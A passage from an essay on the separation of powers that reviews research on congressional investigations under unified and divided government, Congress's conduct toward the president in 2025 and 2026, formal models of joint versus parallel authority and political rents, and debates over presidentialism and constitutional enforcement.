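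Levinson's argument is weaker when members also gain personally from defending Congress. Kriner and Schickler (2014), in *Investigating the President*, point out that the members who lead an investigation gain publicity, which helps them win re-election, while Congress as a whole gains influence. Harry Truman, for example, ran a Senate committee that exposed waste in war production under Franklin Roosevelt, a president of his own party, and the reputation he made there helped him become Roosevelt's running mate in 1944.

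Congressional investigations can damage a president. Kriner and Schickler identified 3,507 hearings between 1953 and 2006 that alleged misconduct in the executive branch, and found that more days of such hearings lowered the president's approval rating. Since unpopular presidents may also attract more hearings, they used the number of days Congress sat each month to isolate the hearings' effect. In a survey experiment, the same charges did more harm when they came from a congressional committee. Another 9,761 hearings reviewed the executive's work without alleging misconduct, and these had no measurable effect on approval. An ambitious member of Congress therefore has more reason to allege misconduct than to review the executive's work.

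### Rivalry that follows party

Madison did not plan for parties, although he helped to found one a few years later. Levinson and Richard Pildes put parties at the centre of their account in *Separation of Parties, Not Powers* (2006). A party's candidates share a label, many policies and many voters, so a president's failure can cost other members of his party their seats. Under unified government, when his party also holds both houses of Congress, the majority has good reason to protect him. Under divided government, when another party controls at least one house, that party gains by exposing his failures. Rivalry between the branches is therefore strong under divided government and may almost disappear under unified government, even though the branches' constitutional powers are the same.

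This matters more because unified government is common. According to NYU Law's *Legal Paper Makes Waves*, the article points out that a single party has controlled the government more often than not since 1832. Levinson and Pildes also doubted that courts could make up for a compliant Congress. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein praised the article but thought it overstated in places. His counterexample was Arlen Specter, the Republican chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, who was trying to protect Congress's powers under a Republican president. Specter's example is evidence that the institutional motive exists, but weaker evidence that it works, because he had achieved little.

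Levinson and Pildes substitute party rivalry for the motive Madison relied on, but they keep most of his institutions. Party rivalry still depends on his separate elections. Without them, voters could not give Congress to one party and the presidency to another, and the president's opponents would not have a majority that can issue subpoenas.

The Constitutionalist objects to calling the result a success for the separation of powers. Members who indulge a president of their own party often call the same act unconstitutional when the other party's president does it. Their opposition may restrain a president for a while, but Congress's powers will then grow and shrink with each election. A reader commenting on the piece argues that Levinson and Pildes misunderstand both the design and the early parties, which politicians created to help the Constitution work.

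### What the investigations show

Investigations are a good test of whether members of Congress will defend their office, because a committee can hold a hearing without the president's signature or a two-thirds majority. If it holds none, its leaders have usually chosen not to.

In the first systematic count, David Mayhew listed major investigations of the executive since 1946 and found, contrary to the party theory, that they were spread roughly evenly between unified and divided government. But he included only those that made the front page of the *New York Times* on at least twenty days, and he counted each one once, however long it ran. Kriner reports that when he and Liam Schwartz updated the list and measured how intense each investigation was, activity rose sharply under divided government, especially when the opposition majority was united.

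Kriner and Schickler later extended the count to every congressional investigation of the executive from 1898 to 2014, nearly 12,000 days of hearings. Writing for the political science site Good Authority, they report that Congress was consistently more willing to investigate under divided government, and that the gap was widest when the parties were furthest apart. From 1937 to 1980, a coalition of southern Democrats and Republicans often cut across party lines, and committees routinely investigated presidents of their own party. Democrats Martin Dies and Howard Smith led hostile inquiries into Roosevelt's agencies, and Democrat J. William Fulbright led similar ones into Lyndon Johnson's interventions in Vietnam and the Dominican Republic. Before 1937 and after 1980, when the parties were more polarised, a president's allies routinely ignored calls for serious investigation.

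Kriner searched the records of every congressional hearing related to the Iraq war from March 2003 to April 2008 and counted those that criticised how the administration was running the war. He found about 50 in almost four years of Republican majorities, and nearly a tenth of those were informal sessions organised by minority Democrats. He found 65 in the first fifteen months after Democrats took control in January 2007. The average rose from just over one day of critical hearings a month to about four. After Kriner adjusted for American casualties, major events and the number of days Congress sat, divided government still roughly doubled the expected number of critical hearings.

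Events explain some of the pattern. Republican committees held a burst of hearings in the summer of 2004, after the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib came to light. But Kriner stresses that Democrats in 2007 mostly investigated failures that people already knew about, such as shortages of body armour. His example of the poor care of wounded soldiers at Walter Reed hospital is less convincing, because the *Washington Post* published its exposé only in February 2007. His data also contain only one change of party control, which came just as the public was turning against the war.

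Other studies show that the effect varies. According to LegBranch's *Bergdahl, Benghazi, and Beyond* (2014), Parker and Dull found more frequent and longer investigations under divided government between 1947 and 2004, but only in the House. *Rooting Out Waste, Fraud, and Abuse*, their separate paper on House committees, found that committees which distribute benefits to members' districts investigated less. Paul Light studied the 100 most significant investigations between 1945 and 2012 for Brookings (2016) and concluded that other factors predicted an investigation's quality and impact better than divided government did. Party rivalry can therefore lead to more hearings without improving their quality.

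The Seventeenth Amendment, which let voters elect senators directly, helps to identify the motive. *Congressional Investigations and the Electoral Connection* compares the Senate and the House before and after the amendment. Voters had always elected the House directly, so it serves as a control for other changes, such as the growth of federal agencies. After the amendment, the Senate became much more likely to investigate under divided government, while the House changed little. The Senate's powers had not grown, but senators now had to please voters, who could reward them for discrediting the other party.

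Congress may leave a president unchallenged because it agrees with him. MacDonald and McGrath (2016) note that legislators have most reason to oversee the executive when the two branches want different policies. Such disagreement could explain much of the difference in oversight between unified and divided government without party loyalty, and it fits the rebellious Democratic chairmen of the 1940s and 1960s. But this explanation doesn't support Madison's argument, because he needed legislators to resist a president who took over their powers even when they liked what he did with them.

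### Disagreement inside a party

The chairmen who investigated Roosevelt and Johnson also show that members of the same party do not always act together. Elinson (2023), in *Intraparty Conflict and the Separation of Powers*, argues that neither Madison's model nor the party model accounts for this. Scholars have treated partisanship as a fixed identity, but Elinson sees it as the product of rules that let members work together or act independently. In his view, American parties are fairly open to internal conflict, which has helped protect the system from the worst effects of partisan warfare.

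Elinson's argument applies whether the president's party or the opposition controls Congress. *The Merits of Faction*, an earlier paper of his, notes that when the president's party has the majority, splits within it often stop Congress from approving the president's agenda. An opposition majority that is split is also likely to struggle to limit the president. The paper draws on the impeachments of Clinton and Trump and on attempts to reform immigration, health care and social security.

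The rules matter because majority leaders can keep divisive issues from reaching a vote, as *Party Divisions and Separation of Powers* (2020) describes. One tool is the Hastert Rule, an informal practice among House Republicans under which the Speaker brings up only bills that most of the party's members support. In the Congress elected in 2024, Republicans held 220 of the 435 House seats, according to USAFacts' *Divided government definition*. If 30 Republicans joined all 215 Democrats behind a bill to defend Congress's control of spending, it would have 245 votes, a comfortable majority. But the other 190 Republicans would oppose it, so a Speaker following the Hastert Rule would not bring it to a vote.

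Elinson's theory explains individual rebellions better than it predicts them. Almost every party has factions, so he can explain any failure to resist by strong leaders and any success by weak ones. He needs to say in advance which rules will let dissenters act. One good candidate is the discharge petition, which forces a House vote once 218 members sign it, even if the Speaker objects.

### Can rules rebuild the motive?

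If rules shape loyalty to a party, other rules might strengthen loyalty to Congress. People who want to revive Madison's motive usually look at committees, staff and careers, because these affect what a member can achieve within Congress. Committee powers are the most straightforward of the three. Kriner and Schickler note that every Senate committee has been able to issue subpoenas since 1946, but most House committees gained that power only in 1974. Subpoena power makes a committee post more valuable to an ambitious member and a hearing harder for an agency to ignore.

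Career rules could matter more. Dies, Smith and Fulbright worked under a seniority system, which gave a committee's chair to its longest-serving majority member, so a chairman who annoyed the president could expect to keep his post. Congress weakened that system in the 1970s. Pildes's *Romanticizing Democracy, Political Fragmentation, and the Decline of American Government* (2014) explains that reformers wanted to reduce the power of the chairs, who were then conservative southern Democrats. Many of those chairmen had used their independence to hold up civil rights laws, so a return to seniority would protect bad causes as well as good ones. In 1995 House Republicans limited their own chairs to six years, which gave them a less lasting position to defend. They also cut committee staff by about a third, which left members more dependent on the agencies they were supposed to question.

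Pildes himself would instead strengthen party leaders so that they can make deals. His main worry is a government that cannot act, and he blames leaders' inability to win their own factions' support, for instance during the 2013 shutdown. Stronger leaders might well prevent shutdowns, but they would also make it harder for members to resist a president of their own party.

Levinson and Pildes had earlier proposed giving the minority party oversight tools during unified government. Minority members already have a partisan motive to check the executive, so the proposal does not depend on anyone becoming less partisan. A 1928 law similarly lets any seven members of the House oversight committee request information from an executive agency, but members have struggled to enforce it in court.

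The majority writes the rules, and under unified government it has little reason to give procedural power to the president's opponents. Any House member can introduce a resolution of inquiry, which asks the executive for information, and can try to force it to the floor if a committee has not acted on it after 14 legislative days. According to the Denver Gazette's *Finger pushing*, House Republicans inserted a provision that prevented such votes during Trump's second term. This was a modest loss because the executive answers fewer than one in three of these resolutions. Kriner was sceptical of procedural reform in general, and doubted that attempts to restore deliberation in Congress would get far while elections stayed close and the parties stayed internally united and far apart.

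### Unified government in 2025 and 2026

Republicans won the presidency and both houses of Congress in 2024, which gave the rival theories a demanding test. Trump claimed wide control over public spending and government staffing, and Congress has an obvious stake in both.

The Impoundment Control Act of 1974 lets a president ask Congress to cancel money it has appropriated, but he must release the funds unless both houses agree within 45 days of session. In July 2025 Congress agreed to cancel about $9 billion. The Washington Examiner's *Comer ratchets up House Oversight tempo with GOP control of Washington* notes that the package ended funding for the public broadcasters NPR and PBS. This cancellation followed the law, even though Congress was reversing its own decisions. But in late August Trump asked to cancel a further $4.9 billion of foreign aid, so near the end of the budget year that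 the money would expire before the 45 days ran out. Susan Collins, the Republican chair of the Senate Appropriations Committee, called such a move a clear violation of the law, but Congress passed nothing to release the money.

The House majority also gave up chances to vote. Firstpost reported that Speaker Mike Johnson repeatedly blocked or delayed measures that Trump opposed, sometimes through obscure procedures. In March 2025, for example, the House prevented a resolution to end one of the emergencies behind Trump's tariffs from reaching its deadline for a vote. It did so by adopting a rule that the remaining days of the year's session would not count as calendar days for that resolution.

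*White House Inspection* (2026), a law review article, lists mass firings of inspectors general, the officials who investigate misconduct inside agencies. It says the heads of two other watchdogs, the Office of Government Ethics and the Office of Special Counsel, also lost their jobs. The law required Trump to give Congress 30 days' notice and reasons before removing an inspector general. Charles Grassley, the Republican chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, joined a Democratic colleague in asking for the reasons, but Congress did not force the president to reverse the firings. Trump also fired members of the Federal Trade Commission, and House Democrats' *100 days of High Costs, Chaos, and Corruption* attacked Republicans for their silence. In September 2025 Senate Republicans changed the chamber's procedure to allow nominees to be confirmed in large groups, and approved 48 in the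 first vote.

Republican senators did resist in some cases. Paul Ingrassia, Trump's choice to head the Office of Special Counsel, withdrew in October 2025 after several of them said they would not support him. Grassley also refused Trump's demand to abandon the blue slip, a custom that lets a senator block nominees for district judge and federal prosecutor in his own state. Control over spending belongs to Congress as a whole, and members gave up much of it, but each senator has personal use of the blue slip. This contrast closely fits Levinson's 2005 argument.

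The number of hearings fell less than one might expect. The House Oversight Committee's *Activities of the Committee on Oversight and Accountability* (2025) records 141 hearings in 2023 and 2024, or about 70 a year, when Biden was president and Republicans ran the House. Its *Chairman Comer Releases Oversight Committee Accomplishments for 2025* reports more than 50 in 2025 under the same chairman, James Comer. Much of the difference was in the targets, which a count of hearings doesn't show. Comer's highlights include several inquiries into Biden's presidency, and the committee's annual report (2025) lists bills "to codify President Trump's agenda" among its achievements. *7 Ways Congress Should Sharpen Its Oversight in 2026* (2026), from the government watchdog POGO, argues that much of Congress's oversight in 2025 went to political disputes or the previous administration.

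The exceptions support Elinson. In November 2025, all the House Democrats and four Republicans signed a discharge petition, giving it the 218 signatures needed to force a vote on releasing the Justice Department's files on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. Trump had opposed it for months, but once a vote was certain, the bill passed by 427 to 1 and he signed it. The discharge rule had let a few dissenters go around the Speaker, and most of their colleagues then preferred not to vote against them. The narrow votes against the war with Iran in June 2026 also needed a few Republicans to break ranks. These rebellions were possible partly because the majorities were small. On spending and appointments, the party theory still explains more of what Congress did.

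### What the theories predict for 2027

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January 2027. Trump will still be president, and Congress will have the same constitutional powers, so the change nearly isolates the effect of party control.

Levinson and Pildes would expect a rapid increase in investigations of the administration, more trouble for its nominees in the Senate, and stricter conditions in spending laws. Some Democrats planned for this before the election. The New York Democrat Lasher, in *A Roadmap for Congressional Oversight and Investigations*, proposed using hearings and subpoenas to examine withheld funds and military action without Congress's consent. If members of Congress acted mainly from Madison's motive to defend their office, the change of party would matter much less. Some Republicans would join the new majority in defending Congress's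 control of spending, and Democrats would support limits that also bind a future president of their own party.

On Levinson's earlier argument, Democrats would put more effort into hearings that embarrass Trump than into lasting gains for Congress, such as more staff or expiry dates on delegated powers. Elinson would look at how united the Democrats are and whether their leaders can keep disagreements off the floor. The veto will still stop most laws that restrict the president unless many Republicans vote to override it. The new majorities will have more effect where they only need to refuse, as with nominations and funding.

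A useful count would include only hearings that allege misconduct, as Kriner and Schickler's does, and would separate hearings about the current administration from those about earlier ones. Even a large increase would not be conclusive, because Parker and Dull found that Congress investigates popular presidents less, and an opposition victory in both houses may itself be a sign that the president is unpopular. A better test would come the next time one party wins the presidency and both houses, when its members of Congress would have to decide whether to use against their own president the powers they had defended in opposition.

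## When dividing authority protects citizens and when it harms them

Officials who are willing to defend their offices can still fail to protect anyone. If the constitution lets each of them act without the others, a ruler refused by one official can turn to a more compliant one. Economists and political scientists have studied this problem with mathematical models of what officials want and what the rules let them do. The models are crude, but they show that the same number of officials can make citizens much safer or much worse off, depending on how the rules combine their decisions.

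### Joint and parallel authority

Suppose a government wants to imprison a newspaper editor who has broken no law, and each official with authority over arrests would refuse the order with probability 0.3, whatever the others do. If one official has sole authority, the editor has a 0.3 chance of staying free. If three officials have joint authority, meaning that an act needs every holder's consent, the arrest goes ahead with probability 0.7³, or 0.343. The editor's chance of staying free rises to 0.657, more than double what it was with one official. If the three have parallel authority, meaning that any of them can act alone, he stays free only if all three refuse. That chance is 0.3³, or 0.027, less than a tenth of what it was with one official.

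Parallel authority is better when people fear a refusal more than an act. The editor is safer when any one of three printers can publish his paper than when all three must agree, because a censor has to win over every printer to stop it. The drawback is that a buyer with bad intentions also needs only one willing seller, and this applies to competing AI companies too.

Joint authority also blocks good acts, by the same arithmetic. If the three officials refused lawful arrests as readily as unlawful ones, they would stop 65.7 percent of the lawful ones, and most real criminals would go free. The arrangement works only if officials can tell lawful arrests from unlawful ones. Suppose they are fairly good at this, and each wrongly refuses a good act with probability 0.1.

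| Rule | Chance of blocking an abusive act | Chance of blocking a good act |
|---|---|---|
| One official decides | 0.300 | 0.100 |
| All three must consent | 0.657 | 0.271 |
| Two of three must consent | 0.216 | 0.028 |
| Any one can act | 0.027 | 0.001 |

Here, a majority vote stops abuse less often than a single official would. Each official is more likely than not to let an abusive act through, and majority voting amplifies whatever most members tend to do.

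Whether joint authority does more good than harm depends on how common abuses are and how much harm they do. If 10 of every 100 proposed acts are abusive, replacing one official with three who hold joint authority stops about 3.6 more abuses and 15.4 more good acts. The change is worthwhile only if an average abuse does more than about 4.3 times as much harm as an average good act does good. A wrongful execution easily meets that test, but a wrongly granted fishing licence probably does not.

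These figures assume that the officials decide independently. If they always decide alike, they block 30 percent of abusive acts under any of the rules, just as one official would. If they follow a common cue half the time and decide independently otherwise, joint authority blocks about 48 percent. The cue may be party loyalty, a shared appointing patron, a mistaken legal adviser or fear of the same mob. Citizens fare worst when the officials all profit from the same abuse but quarrel about everything else, because they will pass the abuse together and hold up the ordinary business of government.

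Officials may also take less care when others share the decision. One who expects a colleague to refuse can avoid the ruler's anger by consenting. If sharing the decision lowered each official's chance of refusing an abusive act from 0.3 to 0.1, three officials together would block only 27 percent of such acts, slightly less than the 30 percent blocked by one official deciding alone. To predict when this will happen, a model has to include what officials gain and lose rather than assume fixed probabilities.

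### Why elections leave a ruler some rent

The best-known model of this kind comes from Persson, Roland and Tabellini's *Separation of Powers and Political Accountability* (1997). They treat a constitution as an incomplete contract because it sets who decides but cannot list every decision in advance. That leaves room for abuse, and they see elections as the main remedy but not a sufficient one.

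*Political Economy Lecture 10* (Acemoglu, 2022) uses a simpler model to explain why elections fall short. A single ruler controls a budget Y every year. He spends part of it on the public and keeps the rest, which economists call his rent. Voters can't stop him during the year, but they can dismiss him at the end of it. They offer to re-elect him as long as he keeps no more than r.

Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the value he puts today on a dollar he will receive next year. If he keeps to the bargain for good, it is worth r + δr + δ²r and so on, which adds up to r/(1 − δ). If he breaks it, he takes the whole budget once and then loses office. He therefore behaves only if

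r/(1 − δ) ≥ Y, which means r ≥ (1 − δ)Y.

With a budget of 100 and a discount factor of δ = 0.8, voters have to leave the officeholder at least 20 a year. If they tried to hold him to 15, good behaviour would be worth 75 to him and stealing the whole budget would be worth 100, so he would steal it.

The least rent falls if the ruler enjoys office for its own sake. Acemoglu includes this benefit, and if the ruler values holding office at 10 a year, it drops from 20 to 12. The rent rises if he cares less about the future. A ruler in his last term can't be re-elected, so in this model he takes the whole budget. Voters also need to know what he took. Persson notes in his lecture slides, *Political Economics II* (2020), that a ruler keeps more when voters can't observe what public services cost, because he can pass off theft as part of that cost.

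### Two officials and one budget

Now suppose that voters divide the office between two officials but let each draw on the budget without the other's permission. If each is allowed a rent of r, either one could instead steal the 100 − r that the other leaves, so voters must set r high enough that r/(1 − 0.8) is at least 100 − r. The smallest such rent is 16.7 per official, so dividing the office raises the total cost to the public from 20 to 33.3. With five officials it would be 55.6. Each official's rent shrinks as the number of officials grows, but the total rises because each must still receive enough to resist a large theft.

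Economists call this a common-pool problem, after fishing grounds that everyone can use and nobody can close. In *Separation of Powers and Accountability*, an earlier version of the paper, Persson, Roland and Tabellini warn that the separation of powers can harm voters by creating this problem through parallel authority over money.

Persson and colleagues' remedy requires the executive and the legislature to have conflicting interests and to agree on policy before it can pass. *The trade-off between governance and checks and balances* (Forteza and Pereyra, 2017) uses a simple version of this idea. The executive decides how much money politicians may take in total, and the legislature then decides how to divide it. If the executive sets the total at 20, the legislature will keep all 20 and leave the executive nothing. The executive expects this and does not want to fund its rival, so it sets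 the total at zero, even if both bodies are dishonest.

A rent of exactly zero is unrealistic because it depends on the legislature being unable to make a believable promise to share. Two bodies that deal with each other every year can make such a promise believable. Suppose the budget contains 20 that voters cannot trace. Each year the executive releases it and the legislature hands half back. If the legislature cheated, it would get 20 instead of 10 that year but nothing afterward. With a discount factor δ of 0.8, keeping the bargain is worth 10/(1 − 0.8), or 50, so the legislature shares. An equal split holds whenever δ is at least one half.

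Persson and colleagues also warn about collusion in their earlier version, and their example shows why it is hard to prevent. Politicians who expect a long stay in office have a reason to behave well, since they have more to lose at the next election, but two who serve together for long also have time to learn to trust each other. Replacing them often would disrupt their bargains but leave each more tempted to steal while he could. Rules that make hidden money visible avoid this trade-off, because voters can then punish both bodies for it. Samuel Bryan complained in 1787 that two of three equal orders would soon combine against the third. This is a real objection to dividing authority, and his only mistake was to treat the combination as inevitable.

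### Paying twice for permission

Geoffrey Brennan and Alan Hamlin raised a different objection in *A Revisionist View of the Separation of Powers* (1994). They compared offices that must act in sequence to successive monopolists, firms that each control one stage in supplying a product. Two such firms can exploit customers more than a single firm controlling both stages could.

A hypothetical ministry sells import licences that cost nothing to process. Demand is Q = 1 − P, where P is the price and Q is the share of merchants willing to pay it. The ministry's revenue, P(1 − P), is highest at a price of 0.50, when half the merchants buy a licence. Their consumer surplus, the total value of the licences to them minus what they paid, is 0.125.

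Now suppose the job is split, so that the ministry sells each licence to a port authority, which resells it to merchants at whatever price it likes. If the ministry charges w, the port authority earns most by charging (1 + w)/2. The ministry expects this and sets w at 0.50, so merchants pay 0.75. Only a quarter of them buy, and their surplus falls to about 0.031. The two offices together collect 0.1875, less than the 0.25 that the ministry collected alone, because each raises its price without counting the sales the other loses.

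If both offices could issue a complete licence, they would undercut each other until the price reached zero, and the merchants' surplus would be 0.5. Parallel authority did not help the editor facing arrest, but it is the best arrangement for a merchant who wants something from the state.

Brennan and Hamlin's result seems to contradict Persson and colleagues' because their models describe different powers. In Persson and colleagues' model, the executive and legislature compete for the same money, and each can stop the other from getting it. In Brennan and Hamlin's, each office sells its own consent and keeps the proceeds, as the Pennsylvania governor did in Franklin's story. The Constitution prevents the crudest form of this trade by banning extra payments to the president. But a senator can still ask for a bridge in his state in return for a vote, and each additional body whose vote a bill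 needs can ask for something too. Joint consent therefore protects people best where officials can refuse but cannot demand anything in return for agreeing.

### Why voters sometimes remove the checks

Voters in several Latin American countries have chosen to weaken checks on their presidents, which is puzzling if checks reduce what politicians take. In 1999, 72 percent of Venezuelan voters approved a constitution that abolished one house of the legislature and moved lawmaking power to President Hugo Chávez. In Ecuador, 64 percent voted to give Rafael Correa similar powers in 2008, and in Bolivia, 61 percent voted to strengthen Evo Morales in 2009. *Why Do Voters Dismantle Checks and Balances?* (Acemoglu, Robinson and Torvik, 2013) offers an explanation that doesn't require the voters to be foolish or deceived.

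In their model, a poor majority elects the president, who cares about both his own income and theirs. A rich minority cannot outvote the poor, but it may be organised well enough to bribe him. Without checks, the president taxes as much as he can, keeps the rent he wants and gives the rest to the poor. The rich cannot gain by bribing him, because he already has so much that another dollar for himself is worth no more to him than another dollar for his voters. A bribe would therefore cost the rich at least as much as it saved them.

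In a model by Acemoglu and colleagues, checks and balances reduce the money a politician can take from office for himself to zero. The first dollar of a bribe is then worth far more to him than a dollar spent on the poor, so the rich can buy him cheaply. For this reason, they call checks a "double-edged sword."

Suppose taxes raise 100 and an unchecked president keeps 20, so the poor get 80 for certain. With checks, they get 100 if the rich don't organise to bribe the president. If the rich do organise, and the president cares mostly about money, the poor get nothing. If the rich organise with probability q, the poor can then expect 100(1 − q) with checks, so they should vote to remove the checks if q is above 0.2. If the president cares more about his voters, the poor still get something when the rich bribe him, so they should keep the checks at a somewhat higher q. Voters are also more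 likely to give up checks where incomes are very unequal or easy to tax, because they then have more to lose if the rich bribe the president.

Voters may still prefer to remove the checks under other constitutional designs. In an online appendix, Acemoglu and colleagues find this both when the legislature can veto every item of policy and when the president sets taxes while the legislature controls spending. In one of their variations, voters have more reason to keep the checks, because the rich must bribe several chambers as well as the president, which makes a policy more expensive to buy. That protection assumes that every chamber represents the poor. Giving the rich a chamber of their own can leave the president with even less, which makes him cheaper to bribe.

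The evidence from Bolivia, Ecuador and Venezuela fits the model only loosely. All three presidents campaigned against an oligarchy that they said controlled the legislature or the old parties. But Acemoglu and colleagues admit that none of the three publicly argued that checks made presidents cheap to bribe, although a candidate would be unlikely to make that argument.

Forteza and Pereyra point to cases that fit that explanation less well. In the 1990s, Alberto Fujimori in Peru and Carlos Menem in Argentina also weakened the checks on their power with popular support, but their privatisation and free-market programmes pleased the rich, who had no reason to bribe them to stop. Forteza and Pereyra think voters in all these countries wanted reforms that the legislature or the courts were blocking, and accepted some corruption to get them.

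In their model, let 1 be the harm of having the wrong policy, and let q now stand for the chance that the country needs the reform. If voters keep the checks, the reform fails and they expect to lose q. If they grant special powers, they expect to lose 1 − q, because the reform may be unnecessary, plus whatever the president steals. If the president steals 0.4, voters should grant the powers when q is above 0.7.

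A president can change voters' estimate by announcing that the country needs the reform, but only if they believe him. When his aims are close to theirs, he asks for powers only with good reason, and at these values voters should always agree. A president who wants the reform regardless, or wants the money, will always announce an emergency, so sensible voters ignore the announcement and rely on their own estimate. They may still grant the powers, and then they sometimes get a reform they didn't need along with the corruption.

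This explanation covers more countries, but partly because of an assumption it makes. The legislature in the model always defends the existing policy, and Forteza and Pereyra acknowledge that the model can't reproduce the cases without such an opponent. They also chose five presidents who succeeded in loosening the checks, so we can't learn much from them about how often voters refuse to loosen checks.

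A more serious gap in both models is that they put a fixed limit on what an unchecked president takes and treat the vote as a single decision. An unchecked president can use his power to make himself harder to remove. When Venezuela's opposition won the legislature in 2015, a supreme court full of government supporters annulled most of what the new legislature passed. Voters who accept a loss of 20 this year may be accepting a much larger one later, when they can no longer vote to restore the checks.

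### What makes a government deadlock

The usual complaint against joint authority is that it prevents reforms from passing. George Tsebelis's *Veto Players* (2002) gave the subject its standard vocabulary. A veto player is a person or body that must agree before a policy can change. Tsebelis argued that the number of veto players matters less than how far apart their preferences are.

Suppose that, on a scale from 0 to 100, the Senate prefers spending of 20, the House 40 and the president 70, and each accepts any change that brings spending closer to what it prefers. If spending is now 50, nothing passes, because the president wants more and both houses want less. Nothing passes at any other level between 20 and 70 either, because the Senate wants less and the president wants more. At 10, all three want an increase and can agree on one. Adding a fourth body that prefers 45 changes nothing,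 because the Senate and the president already block every change it would block. A fourth body that prefers 90 extends the deadlock to any level between 20 and 90.

Stephenson and Nzelibe (2010), in *Political Accountability Under Alternative Institutional Regimes*, reach a similar conclusion by taking voters into account. They compare a president who decides alone, one who needs Congress's consent, and one who may either ask for it or act alone. Voters who suspect a president of bias punish and reward him unevenly, for instance by treating a failed war more harshly than a failure to fight. Voters rely less on this blunt method when Congress must also agree. Requiring Congress's consent therefore does not necessarily make policy change less likely, since a president may face a stricter Congress but more lenient voters.

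Deadlock also preserves whatever is already in place, even if that is an abuse. A president who can veto the repeal of a delegated power can keep that power through deadlock alone. So a division of authority has to specify what happens when its holders cannot agree.

A bargaining model in Persson's slides shows how much the default policy matters. One side proposes a budget, the other can only accept or reject it, and rejection brings the default into effect. Suppose the proposer wants to spend 80 and the other side wants to spend 40. If rejection shuts the government down, with spending at 0, the other side will accept as much as 80, which is no further from 40 than 0 is. If rejection continues last year's budget of 50, the other side will accept nothing above 50. The default alone changes the result by 30, since votes and preferences are the same in both cases.

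In another paper, *Separation of Powers with Ideological Parties*, Forteza and Pereyra model both corruption and disagreement about policy. They find that checks clearly benefit voters when parties are highly polarised and elections are not competitive, even though the distance between the parties suggests that checks should do most harm then. A likely reason is that a party which is sure to win has little to fear from voters, so only the other branch can restrain it.

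### The case against presidents, and the evidence

In *The Perils of Presidentialism* (1990), Juan Linz made the strongest claim about deadlock, that it could destroy democracy. A president and a legislature both win elections, so each can claim to speak for the people, and there is no democratic principle for deciding which of them is right. Fixed terms then keep both in office for years, whereas a prime minister who loses the support of parliament can be out within days. A president who loses the support of Congress may be tempted to rule without it, and if neither side gives way, the army may step in to settle the dispute.

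Linz had to explain the United States, where a presidential system had lasted for two centuries. He thought its loosely organised parties were part of the reason, because presidents could win votes from both parties. American parties have since become much more disciplined, so by his reasoning the country now has less protection than when he wrote.

Ackerman (2000), in *The New Separation of Powers*, also advises other countries against copying the American system, but he wants to keep many of its restraints. He favours "constrained parliamentarianism", in which the cabinet governs only while an elected chamber supports it, and a written constitution, a bill of rights and an independent court limit both. Ackerman observes that the United States did not press its own model on Japan after 1945, although American officers drafted the Japanese constitution. Germans had a reason to avoid a powerful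 elected president, since President Hindenburg had appointed Hitler as chancellor.

Ackerman's design uses joint authority for some decisions and gives one body the last word on others. In Japan, the lower house can choose the prime minister and pass the budget over the upper house's objections, but it needs a two-thirds majority to override it on ordinary laws. The upper house can therefore still check the government. After the opposition won the upper house in 1989, it stopped the government from sending forces to join the build-up to the Gulf War, though it could not leave the country without a budget or a prime minister. The arrangement removes the most dangerous deadlocks but makes a united majority in the lower house very strong.

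Presidential systems may have offsetting advantages. Persson and Tabellini, in *The Size and Scope of Government*, predict that presidential systems leave politicians smaller rents, because politicians compete more, but also provide fewer public goods. Using data from around 1990, they found smaller governments under presidents, even after allowing for other economic and social causes of spending. This is weak evidence that citizens were better protected, because a small budget may mean that politicians stole less or that they could not agree to build schools.

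José Antonio Cheibub tested Linz's argument in *Presidentialism, Parliamentarism, and Democracy* (2007), using data on democracies since the Second World War. Presidential democracies collapsed more often than parliamentary ones, but they were no more likely to collapse when the president's party lacked a majority, which is when Linz's mechanism should have been strongest. Many presidents in that position formed coalitions, much as prime ministers do. Cheibub attributed the difference between the two systems to a history of military rule. Presidential constitutions were common in countries that had recently been under military rule, especially in Latin America, and democracies that follow military rule are fragile whichever system they adopt. Once he took this history into account, the difference largely disappeared.

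Cheibub's findings are hard to reconcile with the view that presidential government is itself the cause of collapse, but they are less decisive about whether it contributes. If deadlock under an earlier president helped bring the military to power, then a history of military rule is partly an effect of presidential government, and adjusting for it hides some of the harm. Countries also did not adopt their constitutions at random, and no statistical adjustment can fully make up for that.

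The army's part in these collapses points to an assumption in all the models that a body can stop an act by refusing its consent. In April 1992 Fujimori, who lacked a majority in Peru's Congress, sent troops to close it, and most Peruvians told pollsters that they approved.

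## What makes rival branches obey the constitution that created them

Fujimori could close Peru's Congress because the army obeyed him, while Congress had only its legal right to meet. The American president also commands the army, and neither Congress nor the Supreme Court does. Federalist 51 leaves a gap here, because the Constitution creates the rival offices but depends on them to enforce it. A president strong enough to ignore Congress's control of spending could presumably also ignore the rules that make Congress his rival.

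In *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes argued that laws cannot bind a sovereign who can repeal them whenever they trouble him. *Parchment and Politics* (Levinson 2011) takes up this problem in the American case, arguing that Madison's design needs officials who gain by defending its limits, and that the arrangements giving those officials power must themselves last. Madison dismissed written rights as parchment but assumed that the written rules about who votes on what would be followed, though both depend on the same document. Relying on courts doesn't solve the problem, because someone must still explain why, in a phrase Levinson borrows from the legal scholar Matthew Stephenson, "people with money and guns ever submit to people armed only with gavels".

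### A signal for resistance

One answer is that people outside the government enforce the rules, if they can agree on when to act. Weingast (1997), in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, treats the policing of rights as a coordination problem among citizens. In a simple example with invented numbers, farmers and merchants each start with 8, and a ruler demands an unlawful tax of 3 from each group. Resisting costs a group 1. If both resist, the ruler gets nothing and falls from power. If only one does, he defeats it and collects the tax from both.

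| What each group has left (farmers, merchants) | Merchants resist | Merchants give way |
|---|---|---|
| Farmers resist | 7, 7 | 4, 5 |
| Farmers give way | 5, 4 | 5, 5 |

Each group does best by copying the other. If the farmers expect the merchants to resist, they should join them and keep 7; otherwise they should pay and keep 5. Resisting is the better choice when they think the chance of the merchants joining them is above one third. The same groups, with the same strength, can therefore end up free or oppressed depending on what they expect of each other.

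A constitution can change those expectations. If farmers would rise only against unlawful taxes and merchants only against unlawful arrests, the ruler can safely impose both because he faces only one group at a time. But if he breaks a well-known rule, such as a ban on taxes without a vote of parliament, both groups have the same occasion to act, and each knows that the other has seen the violation. A ruler who expects them to act together is better off obeying, so the rule can hold without an outside enforcer.

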